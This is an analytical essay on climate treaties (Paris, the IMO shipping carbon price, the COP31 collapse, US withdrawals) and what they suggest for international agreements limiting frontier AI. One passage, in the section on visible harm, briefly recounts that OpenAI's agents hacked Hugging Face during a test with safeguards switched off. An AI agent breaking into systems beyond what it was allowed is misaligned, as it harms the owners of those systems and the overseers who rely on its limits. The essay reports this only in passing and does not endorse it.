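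The final draft of the Paris Agreement said that developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead by adopting economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. American lawyers noticed that "shall" would create a legal duty, which would probably require a Senate vote. The French hosts treated the word as a drafting error and changed it to "should" shortly before delegates adopted the agreement.

The Senate was only one reason the agreement's emissions targets were not binding. China and India had long refused binding limits on their own emissions, and countries had failed to agree on a successor to Kyoto in Copenhagen in 2009. Even if the Senate had been more willing to accept binding limits, China and India might still have refused them.

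#### Does peer pressure raise targets?

The Paris system has no penalties, so it relies on governments responding to one another. Each is supposed to see what the others have pledged, face criticism if it does too little, and offer more in the next round. *The Power of Peers* (Van Coppenolle, 2025) tested this with the first two rounds of pledges from about 140 countries.

She measured a pledge by how much the world would warm by 2100 if every country were equally ambitious. She judged each country by whichever of three standards of fairness favored it most. Her model predicts a country's second pledge from its own first pledge, its peers' average first pledge, and factors such as income, democracy and income from fossil fuels. If peers influence pledges, a country with more ambitious peers should make a more ambitious second pledge than an otherwise similar country.

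The results depend on how peers are defined. Among countries in the same region, each extra degree of ambition in the neighbours' first pledges was associated with about 0.27 degrees more ambition in a country's second pledge. Pledges also converged among countries with similar levels of democracy and, less certainly, among those that vote alike at the UN. Pledges diverged among countries with similar incomes. There was no link between the pledges of countries that negotiate together in the UN climate talks, belong to many of the same international organisations, or have heads of government with similar ideologies.

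This is modest evidence of peer influence, and weaker evidence that the Paris review itself raises pledges. Van Coppenolle describes her results as correlations, and neighbours may make similar pledges because they suffer the same droughts or have the same energy sources. Every party goes through the review, so there is no comparison group of countries without it. If pressure from fellow members were raising pledges, we would also expect to see it among countries that spend weeks each year negotiating together, but there is no sign of it there.

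Criticism may also work best on the governments that need it least. In 2023 Astrid Dannenberg and colleagues reported a survey of diplomats and scientists involved in climate talks. They thought naming and shaming was most effective in countries with good political institutions, a public worried about climate change and credible targets. This fits Pevehouse's expectation that populist leaders will ignore criticism from abroad, though the survey recorded expert opinion, not how governments behaved.

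Conditions at home seem to matter more. Tørstad and colleagues compared the first pledges of 170 countries and found that democracies and countries vulnerable to climate change promised more, while richer countries and those that earned a lot from coal promised less. These conditions mattered more than public attitudes, the most influential of which was where people stood between nativism and cosmopolitanism. That measure is closer to nationalism than to populism.

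#### Pledges and policies

Higher pledges do not always lead to stronger policies. In *Comparing the Sequence of Climate Change Mitigation Targets and Policies*, Nascimento, den Elzen and colleagues (2023) projected emissions to 2030 for 25 economies that produce four-fifths of the world's total. Almost a quarter of these economies had raised their pledges without adopting enough policies to meet their original ones.

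In most of the 25, the updated pledge allowed more emissions than existing policies were expected to produce. Suppose a country's policies will bring its emissions down to 90 million tonnes, and it tightens its target from 110 million to 100 million. The new target is stricter, but the country can meet it without doing anything more. Downs and colleagues identified this problem in treaties generally, and it arises especially easily when countries set their own targets.

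Policies have improved, however. Nascimento and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2021, policies in the G20 group of large economies had reduced the group's projected emissions to 15 per cent below the projections made in 2015.

#### The emissions gap

Governments agreed in Paris to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares their pledges with what those goals require. In October 2026 UNEP concluded that governments could no longer prevent warming from exceeding 1.5°C by a significant margin. The best outcome it still considers possible is a peak of 1.7 to 1.8°C, followed by a return to 1.5°C by 2100.

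To achieve that, countries would have to cut emissions from 2025 levels by 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). If every country kept its pledge, emissions would fall by 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and 11 to 15 per cent by 2035. The gap in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes, more than a quarter of the 58.4 billion tonnes the world emitted in 2025. Even staying below 2°C would require emissions 6 billion tonnes lower than the pledges allow, according to UNEP's summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

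Only about two-thirds of countries had submitted new pledges by the time of UNEP's assessment. The original deadline was February 2025, so many governments had neglected even the procedural part of the agreement, which is the part that binds them.

UNEP expects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries meet their pledges in full and 2.8°C under current policies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action*. A year earlier, it expected 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries met their pledges in full. Changes between editions of its report can be misleading because UNEP also revises its methods. New methods accounted for 0.1°C of the apparent improvement between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and the coming American exit from the Paris Agreement was expected to cancel another 0.1°C, according to University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025).

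Over the longer term, growth in world emissions has slowed, from an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year after that. UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering warming projections over its first ten years, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025).

It is hard to establish how large that role was. Solar and wind power spread faster than even optimistic forecasters had expected, mainly because they became cheap. The agreement may have helped by persuading governments and investors that demand would last, but China's industrial policy and earlier German subsidies had been driving prices down for years. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others, all but a few of them members of the agreement, increased theirs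 by 7.2 billion.

### What binding rules gained and cost

The Montreal Protocol had the strongest penalties of the binding treaties and attracted the most members, so hard commitments do not necessarily reduce participation. Participation depended on which states the penalties hit. Montreal penalized states for staying out, while Kyoto penalized only those that joined and then missed their targets, so a government with doubts was safer staying out. The Paris Agreement has no penalty for staying out or missing a target, and nearly every state could join without changing its policies.

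Barrett doubts the value of trade penalties in climate policy, which suggests that they would not have saved Kyoto. Fossil fuels were also harder to replace than CFCs. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could profit from selling the replacements, while in 1997 the alternatives to fossil fuels were expensive. Governments accepted strict rules on CFCs partly because complying cost little, so the Montreal Protocol's better results reflect an easier problem as well as a better design.

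The Senate's votes in 1997 and 2022 help separate the effect of resentment toward China from that of economic interests at home. Both times, senators unanimously objected to treating China as a developing country. In 1997, Kyoto was also expected to cost American industry a lot, and the Senate never voted on the treaty itself. In 2022, American industry expected to gain, and 21 Republicans supported a binding treaty that gave China the advantage they had just objected to. Resentment of a rival was not enough to defeat an agreement that powerful American companies wanted. Two votes 25 years apart cannot rule out other explanations, but they fit Aklin and Mildenberger's emphasis on domestic winners and losers.

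Populists in office had little to do with most of these outcomes. The Senate set its conditions for Kyoto under Clinton, and Bush, whom few scholars classify as a populist, rejected the treaty. Obama's negotiators removed binding targets from the Paris text because of decades-old opposition to such treaties in the Senate. Canada's exit under Harper is the least clear case.

Politicians who weren't elected as populists can still use populist arguments, and complaints about lost jobs and favours to China were common in American climate politics long before Trump made them. Distrust of elites may therefore have contributed to the American rejection of Kyoto. But the record shows that ordinary legislators, responding to industries and voters in their own states, could keep the United States out of Kyoto and weaken the Paris Agreement, which had no binding emissions target for Trump to break when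 he became president.

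## What happened to climate agreements when governments turned hostile

Donald Trump has taken the United States out of the Paris Agreement twice, although the agreement demanded little of the country. He is now also withdrawing it from the UN climate convention that underlies the agreement. His administration helped to stop a carbon price on shipping from becoming international law. In November 2026 the annual UN climate summit failed for a different reason, when some of the governments that most wanted action rejected its main text as too weak.

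### The American exits

On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing the United States to leave 66 international organisations and treaties. They include the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). The list resulted from a February 2025 order requiring Secretary of State Marco Rubio to identify commitments "contrary to the interests of the United States", Scientific American reported.

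Just Security points out that the memorandum defined withdrawal from UN bodies as "ceasing participation in or funding to" them. A country can stop attending meetings at any time, but it must give written notice to leave a treaty. The United States gave this notice for the convention on 27 February 2026, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026).

| Agreement | Notice given | Exit | Return |
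|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement, first exit | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 | 19 February 2021 |
| Paris Agreement, second exit | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | None so far |
| UN climate convention | 27 February 2026 | Due on 27 February 2027 | – |

In early December 2026 the United States was therefore outside the Paris Agreement but still a party to the convention. A country can remain a party without taking much part. The administration sent no delegation to the 2025 climate summit in Brazil (COP30), when the United States still belonged to both treaties. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the convention, in 1992, and the first country to announce that it would leave.

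#### How a later president could rejoin

Some Democrats want to reverse these exits. *Democrats Signal US Return to Global Climate Talks* (Berwyn, 2026) reports that members of Congress who attended the November 2026 summit said they hoped to rebuild the country's credibility. A president can act alone to rejoin the Paris Agreement, as Joe Biden did, but a future president would first have to rejoin the convention, because only its members can join the agreement.

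Rejoining is quick under international law. A state becomes a party to the convention 90 days after submitting its acceptance, and to the Paris Agreement after another 30 days. A president who took office on 20 January 2029 and acted the same day could return the country to the convention by 20 April and to the Paris Agreement by 20 May.

American law is less clear about rejoining, because the Senate already approved the convention unanimously in 1992. The law professor Jean Galbraith argues that a president's withdrawal does not cancel the Senate's consent, so a later president could rejoin without another vote. Harold Koh, another law professor, argued in 2018 that presidents have no general power to leave international agreements on their own, according to *Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* (2026). If Koh is right, Trump's notice was improper, and it would be odd to ask the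 Senate to approve the same treaty again.

Other lawyers expect rejoining to be harder. DT Vollmer thinks it may be extremely difficult without a two-thirds vote in the Senate, according to SEEC's *US will stand alone outside world's climate treaty*. No court has decided whether that vote is required. In E&E News's *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, Michael Gerrard of Columbia University says courts might refuse to decide. They could call it a political matter or find that nobody has the right to sue.

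If the courts don't intervene, a president could probably rejoin without a new Senate vote, just as presidents have left treaties without one. But if Vollmer is right, a single president has undone a unanimous Senate vote, and rejoining would require the votes of 67 senators. Since 1992, the only climate treaty to win that many has been the Kigali Amendment, which American industry wanted.

#### Argentina's choice

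No other country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. Argentina was the most likely to do so. Its president, Javier Milei, is a free-market populist who attacks the political class as a "caste" and has called global warming a socialist lie. In November 2024 he ordered his negotiators home from that year's climate summit after three days. In February 2025 he announced that Argentina would leave the World Health Organization, about two weeks after Trump announced that the United States would leave.

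Argentina nevertheless stayed in the Paris Agreement. In November 2026 its government submitted a new climate target, almost two years late, and sent a delegation to the summit in Turkey. *Falta de ambición* (Avramow, 2026) reports that the new target loosened the country's limit on emissions. Each new target under the Paris Agreement is supposed to go further than the last, but there is no penalty for a country whose target does not.

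Milei could therefore stay in the Paris Agreement and still have much of the freedom that leaving would have given him. Leaving could also have damaged Argentina's trade, because the European Union's agreement with Mercosur, the South American bloc that includes Argentina, treats membership of the Paris Agreement as an essential condition. Argentina followed Trump in leaving one organisation but stayed in the Paris Agreement, which its president had more reason to dislike. This is evidence against the idea that populists will copy one another's exits, although one country is not much of a test.

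#### What populism explains about the exits

The reversals match changes of president much better than changes in American interests, since the country's coal, oil and gas industries had a stake in the Paris Agreement throughout. But Trump's party may explain as much as his populism. In May 2017, 22 Republican senators urged him to leave the agreement, including the majority leader, Mitch McConnell, whom hardly anyone would call a populist.

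The exit from the convention is less typical of the Republican Party. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed it, and his son stayed in it after rejecting the Kyoto Protocol. Cost is a poor explanation too, since the convention sets no binding limit on American emissions. The administration described the agreements and bodies it was leaving as "anti-American, useless, and wasteful", according to Lawfare's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026). "Anti-American" is nationalist, and "useless" and "wasteful" are common arguments for budget cuts, but none of these words sets ordinary people against an elite.

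### The shipping carbon price

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency in London, writes the rules for international shipping, which produces nearly 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Its 176 members have one vote each. In 2023 they agreed to cut shipping's emissions to net zero "by or around 2050", and in 2025 they negotiated a plan for getting there, the Net-Zero Framework. It would be the first global rule to make a whole industry pay for its emissions, according to Zaritsky and Patrick (2026), in *Who Gets to Tax the Seas?*

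#### How the framework would work

The framework would apply to large ships, which account for 85 per cent of the industry's emissions. It sets two standards, both tightening every year, for the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of energy from a ship's fuel, including emissions from producing the fuel. Under the 2025 text, a ship that misses only the stricter standard pays $100 a tonne on its shortfall. A ship that misses both pays $380 a tonne on the part of its shortfall beyond the easier standard and $100 a tonne on the rest.

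Under the 2025 text, a ship that emits 10,000 tonnes a year and runs on fuel that exactly matches the IMO's baseline for measuring progress would pay $282,000 for 2028. The stricter standard for that year was 17 per cent below the baseline and the easier one 4 per cent below, so the ship would be 1,700 tonnes over the first and 400 tonnes over the second. It would pay $380 a tonne on the 400 tonnes above the easier standard and $100 a tonne on the other 1,300. That is about $28 for each tonne it emitted, far less than either fee, although the bill would grow as the standards tightened.

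Ships that beat both standards would earn credits, which their owners could sell to the owners of the worst performers. The fees would go into an IMO-run fund that would reward the very cleanest ships, help poorer countries with higher shipping costs and support their switch to cleaner fuels. Zaritsky and Patrick cite researchers who doubt that the fees would raise enough even for the rewards.

#### From approval to a second deferral

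In April 2025 American diplomats walked out of the negotiations and threatened "reciprocal measures" against any country that supported the framework. Sixty-three countries still voted to approve the text, and 16 voted against. Adopting it would require a two-thirds majority in a second vote that October.

Before the October meeting, the Trump administration made more specific threats, including visa restrictions, port fees, commercial penalties and sanctions on officials who promoted the plan. On 17 October Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning for a year, and delegates agreed by 57 votes to 49.

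The voting rules helped the opponents, who needed only a simple majority to adjourn and so never had to show how many countries would vote against the framework itself. But the framework would probably have struggled in an adoption vote too. If the same 106 delegations had voted, it would have needed 71 in favor, and only 49 had opposed the delay. The threats may not explain all of the lost support, since some governments had their own doubts about the cost. Still, the framework had won four-fifths of the yes and no votes in April, and six months later its supporters could not bring it to a vote.

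Delegates met again in London in the week ending 4 December 2026 and deferred the decision a second time. Most countries still backed the framework's basic design, but a handful prevented progress, according to WRI's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The supporters included the European Union, China, Brazil and small island states. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) names the United States and Saudi Arabia among the strong opponents. Governments will hold further talks in April and October 2027, so a carbon price could start in 2029 at the earliest, with ships complying from 2030.

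They may also end up with a weaker rule. The delegates approved a compromise text as the likely basis for the next talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the text would replace the two standards with a single one, which would split into two at an unspecified later date. The text contains no new figures for how fast emissions must fall. It would also let a shipping company that missed its target invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. The company could keep the returns, so it might make money from missing the target.

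Tonga objected that the text only postponed the main disagreements until the next session. The island states had already compromised in 2025, when they accepted the framework instead of the flat levy they wanted on all shipping emissions. Tuvalu's foreign minister has now said the island states could take the dispute to another forum, such as the International Court of Justice.

#### Global taxes and American gas

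In September 2026 Trump said that "while I am president, there will be no global taxes". Zaritsky and Patrick think his administration objects more to taxes that the US Treasury neither collects nor spends than to taxing ships. The United States had begun charging its own port fees on Chinese ships three days before the October 2025 vote, though it soon suspended them.

This sovereigntist argument has some force. Shipping companies would pass most of the cost on to cargo owners and consumers, including Americans, and no national legislature would have voted to spend the money. Leaving the agreement would not have spared Americans the cost, because foreign ships carry most of their seaborne trade. The Senate did accept majority votes in the Montreal Protocol, but those votes could only bring deadlines forward, whereas the shipping framework would raise money.

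Zaritsky and Patrick cite an IMO assessment that put the cost at only about $15 per American a year by 2030, or roughly $5 billion for the whole country. Americans would get little of that money back, because few of the ships and clean-fuel producers that would earn rewards are American. A sovereigntist could reply that the principle matters regardless of the amount.

The administration also has a commercial motive, because the United States is the world's largest exporter of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which some ships use as fuel. In August 2026 the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission said that "any viable proposal" must count LNG towards compliance. She has claimed that LNG could supply 60 per cent of ships' fuel. Zaritsky and Patrick reckon that, if she is right, the extra demand could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year, several times the estimated cost to American consumers.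 The American counter-proposal is a voluntary reward scheme for which LNG would qualify.

A principled objection to global taxes and an interest in gas are both reasons to reject the framework, so the American position does not show which matters more. If a carbon price gave full credit for LNG, a government concerned mainly about gas might accept it, but one that meant what Trump said about global taxes would still refuse.

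American hostility to foreign carbon charges is also older than Trump's presidency. In 2012 the European Union tried to make foreign airlines pay for emissions on flights to and from Europe. The Senate passed a bill to shield US airlines without a single objection, and Barack Obama signed it. Trump's government, by contrast, threatened other countries and their officials over how they voted. A populist who thinks that international officials are a self-serving elite may find such threats easier to make, but any country as powerful as the United States could make them. Saudi Arabia, a monarchy without national elections, opposed the framework just as firmly to protect its oil.

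The shipping industry, which would have to pay, was not the main obstacle. The International Chamber of Shipping, one of its largest trade bodies, was disappointed by the December delay and said shipowners urgently needed certainty before investing in ships that use new fuels. Support from the regulated companies had helped win over the Senate on the Kigali Amendment, but here the opposing governments cared more about the companies selling the fuel.

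### The collapse of the Antalya pact

Turkey hosted the 2026 climate summit, COP31, in Antalya, and Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, ran the negotiations. Summit presidents usually seek a "cover decision", a political statement that accompanies the detailed decisions on finance, adaptation and other subjects. Nearly 200 governments decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a cover decision.

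The proposed statement, called the Antalya pact, promoted carbon capture and left out any commitment to move away from fossil fuels, according to Euronews' *Is no deal better than a bad deal?* (2026). Saudi Arabia and Russia opposed including such a commitment, as Política Argentina's *COP31* (2026) reported. Ireland's climate minister, whose country held the European Union's presidency, refused to endorse a text that did not mention fossil fuels, as did Panama, the Marshall Islands and other vulnerable countries. A last attempt to include a veiled reference to fossil fuels did not satisfy them, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate deal collapses in chaotic end to COP31* (2026). The summit ended on 22 November, two days late and without a pact.

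#### Two accounts of who was to blame

Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) mainly reports that the European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected a weak text. Many developing countries complained separately about slow progress on funding and indecision over a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to climate change. Governments still adopted many of the detailed decisions, though most were limited or procedural. Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries signed up to a goal for electricity to supply 35 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035.

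Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, give a very different account. Their paper was published by the Third World Network, a campaigning research group that sides with developing countries. They blame the European Union for threatening to walk out unless the text referred to the transition away from fossil fuels. They say many developing countries disliked the pact but would have adopted it. Some of these countries' negotiators also thought the Europeans were hypocritical, because Europe had turned to African countries for gas.

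The two accounts agree that the European Union refused the text, but differ over whether the EU was asking for something new. Governments had already agreed in Dubai in 2023 to transition away from fossil fuels, so the Europeans could say the pact was a step backwards. Chatterjee and Kung reply that the dispute was about a "roadmap" for the transition. Brazil had launched the roadmap as a voluntary initiative while presiding over the 2025 summit, and governments had never agreed to include it in a formal decision.

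Each side also claimed to speak for most of the world. According to Chatterjee and Kung, the Europeans said that 130 countries supported the roadmap, while the groups that did not support it contained more than 100 developing countries. The process has fewer than 200 members, so at least thirty countries must have been counted on both sides. The small island states and the poorest countries were divided among themselves, which may explain some of the overlap. There was no vote to settle the count, and Chatterjee and Kung rely on unnamed sources for what happened in closed meetings.

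Either Saudi Arabia or the European Union could have saved the pact, the first by accepting a sentence about fossil fuels or the second by doing without one. Blaming only one of them requires first deciding what the text should have contained.

Populism explains little of this. The dispute was between governments that sell fossil fuels, governments that fear rising seas and governments that wanted more money, and it was some of the strongest supporters of international climate policy who finally refused. They risked little by refusing, because the pact would have placed no binding limit on anyone's emissions. The more practical loss was that governments failed to agree on their work programme for cutting emissions and on guidance for national targets, both of which now pass to the next summit.

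### Why blocking did more than leaving

The American exits ended only the United States' own obligations, and the other parties' Paris targets stayed in place. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that a withdrawal does not usually end an international organisation, although the risk rises when a founding member leaves. The Paris Agreement may also have survived because it requires so little of its members. Few countries made their Paris targets depend on what the United States did, unlike the group of four in the earlier ten-state example.

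In the shipping talks, by contrast, the United States and its allies prevented an obligation from applying to anyone. They had the most power before the rule existed, because supporters still needed two-thirds of the votes and a delay was enough to stop them. Majority voting did not protect the framework, since a powerful country could threaten the voting countries one by one. Requiring consensus would have been worse, because Saudi Arabia could then have blocked the framework by itself in April 2025.

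The damage may also last longer. If Galbraith is right, a new president could bring the United States back into both climate treaties within four months. But shipowners are still ordering ships that will burn fossil fuels for decades, and a carbon price that starts in 2030 will come too late to influence those orders.

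## How far climate experience carries over to AI

Climate treaties are a good guide to AI agreements only where the two problems are alike. They differ in who has to agree, who pays, what inspectors can see and how much time negotiators have. For example, governments can still charge a ship for its emissions years after the owner ordered it, but they may be unable to control an AI model once one company has built it and others have copied it.

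### Fewer countries and companies

The United States and China produce roughly two-fifths of the world's greenhouse gases, so a climate pact between them would not cover most emissions. Frontier AI is far more concentrated. The two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models, according to a chart by Poleg based on data from the research organisation Epoch AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

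Agreements are easier to negotiate among fewer parties. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner contrasts billions of carbon emitters with a handful of AI laboratories and "a dozen or two states that matter", and thinks AI might be the more tractable problem for that reason. But when there are fewer parties, losing one does more damage. The Paris Agreement survived two American withdrawals, while a frontier AI agreement probably could not, so a single country's election matters more for AI than for climate.

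The chip supply gives negotiators a control point that climate diplomats never had, since no single company supplies the world's coal. But it is an awkward one, because Taiwan could not simply sign a treaty like any other member. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and most governments do not recognise the island as a state.

The group of leading countries may also grow. Stanford HAI describes a model that matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. If cheaper methods let more countries build leading models, more of them will have to agree. The need for agreement among many countries was one of the things that made climate treaties so hard.

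### Who pays and who loses work

A carbon price of $50 a tonne adds about 44 cents to a gallon of petrol, and drivers notice it whenever they fill up. By contrast, a limit on training frontier models would fall first on AI companies, chip makers and their investors. The industry's capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Most AI computing power probably does not go to the frontier laboratories, so many everyday services could keep running as before under such a limit.

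Rising electricity prices may strengthen public support for limits on AI. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* lists higher electricity bills among the risks of leaving AI ungoverned. It also cites a report that local opposition has halted or delayed roughly $156 billion of investment in American data centres. Voters who would punish a government for a carbon tax might reward it for restricting data centres. But if regulators instead made the companies pay for the new power stations and cables they need, this support would weaken without the models becoming any safer.

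Climate policy threatens workers in coal, oil and gas, who know who they are and often live near one another. With AI, the main threat to jobs comes from letting development continue. Resources warns that tens of millions of workers, from truck drivers to accountants, could lose their jobs, though it accepts that the scale is still debated. A Pew survey cited in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) found that most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. An AI treaty could thus appeal to the kind of worker climate policy alienated.

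An AI treaty might disappoint people who support it to protect jobs, because neither of the two proposed treaties would stop employers from replacing staff with existing models. A cap on computing power would also put some of the people who build data centres out of work, and they would be as easy to identify as coal miners.

### How populism enters differently

Climate policies based on experts' warnings raised costs for ordinary people, which let populists present them as something comfortable officials imposed on people who drive to work. Limits on AI would apply first to some of the world's richest companies, so the same anger could increase support for those limits.

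The public might pay later, through slower income growth. Suppose AI would raise the growth of household incomes from 2 to 3 per cent a year, and a treaty prevented this. A household earning $80,000 today would earn about $97,500 in ten years instead of $107,500. That loss of $10,000 a year is much more than most carbon taxes cost a household, but nobody would be billed for it, and people seldom protest about income they never had. If the gains from AI went mainly to investors, most households would lose much less.

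Opposition to limits on AI could grow once people depend on it. A limit that made a popular service more expensive, or delayed a medicine, would give populists real victims to point to. *Notes from the other existential risk* observes that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. Cutting emissions also gets cheaper as clean technology improves, whereas restraining AI would mean giving up more each year if the benefits it prevented kept growing. Populist anger could therefore help a government join an AI treaty and later help its successor leave.

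Experts are also less separate from industry in AI than in climate politics, where a voter could side with the scientists or with the oil companies. Some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from the people who build it. Fauchet reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on capability limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI better. A populist who distrusts both experts and corporations can therefore object to AI developers on both grounds.

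Climate campaigners spent years emphasising scientific consensus and catastrophe, but *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that effects on daily life were more persuasive. The same seems true of AI. At the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, the loudest applause went to an appeal about children, not bioweapons. But a frontier treaty would do little about everyday harms, so a campaign that won support by talking about children and chatbots might produce a law on those instead of a treaty.

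### Visible harm and hidden violations

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025) argues that most global coordination problems get easier with time, because the damage eventually makes cooperation look worthwhile. The essay argues that this may not happen with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The reward for cheating is unusually large, and the consequences may not be unmistakable until the worst harm has happened, when it is too late to learn from it.

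Visible damage has done little to spur climate policy. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Pakistan's floods in 2022 and the European heatwaves of 2026, none of which led to change in proportion to the problem. It describes the same pattern after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. People were shocked, others replied that the safeguards had been deliberately switched off for the test, and news coverage turned to other subjects.

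Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) take a more hopeful view of disasters in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper on AI crises. They credit the 1986 Chernobyl accident with producing international norms on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis with producing new banking rules. They find that crises lead to better rules where institutions, experts and monitoring systems already exist. Nuclear power and banking had these before their disasters. AI has only a few young safety institutes, so a crisis might do less to improve its rules.

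Cheating on an AI agreement is also harder to detect. CFCs spread through the atmosphere, so foreign monitoring stations could help trace illegal emissions from China. A training run releases nothing comparable into the air, although its power use may show that a large computer is running. AI chips, unlike nuclear material, do not give off radiation that border detectors can pick up, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out.

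After inspectors find the chips, they still need to know what the chips are doing. One approach is a mathematical proof that a computer ran a particular model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a method that took 803 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development.

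Any system for verifying an AI agreement would have to withstand determined cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade detection. The Paris Agreement never had to withstand such cheating, because a country that can openly miss its target has little reason to hide anything.

### Military value

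Unlike carbon emissions, AI can make an army stronger, and armies already use it to choose targets. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used an AI system called Maven in its strikes on Iran in February 2026. The paper cites a Military Times investigation that found Maven's outdated data was the likely reason a missile destroyed a school. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead there. The case is a reason to limit military AI, but it also shows how much armed forces already rely on the technology.

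AI's military value gives opponents of a treaty an argument that does not depend on populism. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China would sign an AI arms control agreement and cheat, while American law would make American companies comply. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) stresses how much AI could amplify a state's power. The danger of one-sided compliance is real, but Washington faced it with Moscow too and still signed nuclear treaties that let each side inspect the other.

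Disputes about fairness would also differ. In climate talks, Americans complained that China escaped limits by calling itself a developing country. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) recounts that the House of Representatives voted unanimously against that status as recently as 2023. In AI talks, China might be the one to complain. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to an estimate in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, so an equal limit on both countries could make China's second place permanent.

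### Speed and second chances

The members of the UN climate convention needed 21 annual conferences to reach the Paris Agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022, by Stanford HAI's count. At that pace, it would be about eleven times larger after two years of talks.

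Drafting early can save some of this time. Chatham House notes that an American draft of the HFC amendment was ready years before governments agreed to it in Kigali. The Montreal Protocol also lets governments tighten existing limits without new votes in national legislatures, and a similar rule would suit AI. Fauchet expects any AI standard to need revision within a year or two, far sooner than the Paris Agreement's five-year cycle.

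A lapse in an AI treaty could be much harder to repair than a lapse in a climate treaty. If the United States, which emits about 6 billion tonnes a year, left the Paris Agreement for four years and emitted 5 per cent more than it otherwise would have, it would add 1.2 billion tonnes, or 2 per cent of what the world emits in a year. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, but a later government could make up for much of the excess by cutting emissions faster.

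Four years is a very long time in AI. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. If a company used the lapse to train a prohibited model and published its weights, no later government could recall every copy.

A model that stays on its developer's servers is easier to withdraw, but a government can switch it off without removing the ability to build another like it. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, by Muhammad Amir for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, describes how the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic disabled them for everyone, but noted that people could already reproduce the vulnerability behind the order in rival systems.

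### Which treaty to copy

Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, takes the Paris Agreement as her model in Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*. She would keep its broad membership and regularly updated commitments but add independent tests, compulsory incident reports and bodies that could impose consequences. These additions would deal with military distrust much better than pledge and review does. They would also remove the main attraction of the Paris design, which is that governments can join without accepting much.

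Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* describes the same trade-off between participation and enforcement, and notes that most experts who compare the two fields prefer a scientific body to a treaty. The UN now has such a body. Perlo uses the climate summits mainly as a warning about delay and wants governments to start drafting binding terms before scientists agree on the risks. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, prefer a framework convention that would cover many subjects but contain specific obligations where states already agree. This would avoid a first treaty with no specific obligations, but the United States and China do not yet agree on any limit for frontier models.

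*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead calls the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties the strongest precedents, because they combine legal duties with inspections. These treaties fit AI's military value much better than climate treaties do, but they fit its commercial uses badly. Many voters use AI at work, which was never true of enriched uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that AI is a general-purpose technology and that the comparison raises false hopes of controlling its spread.

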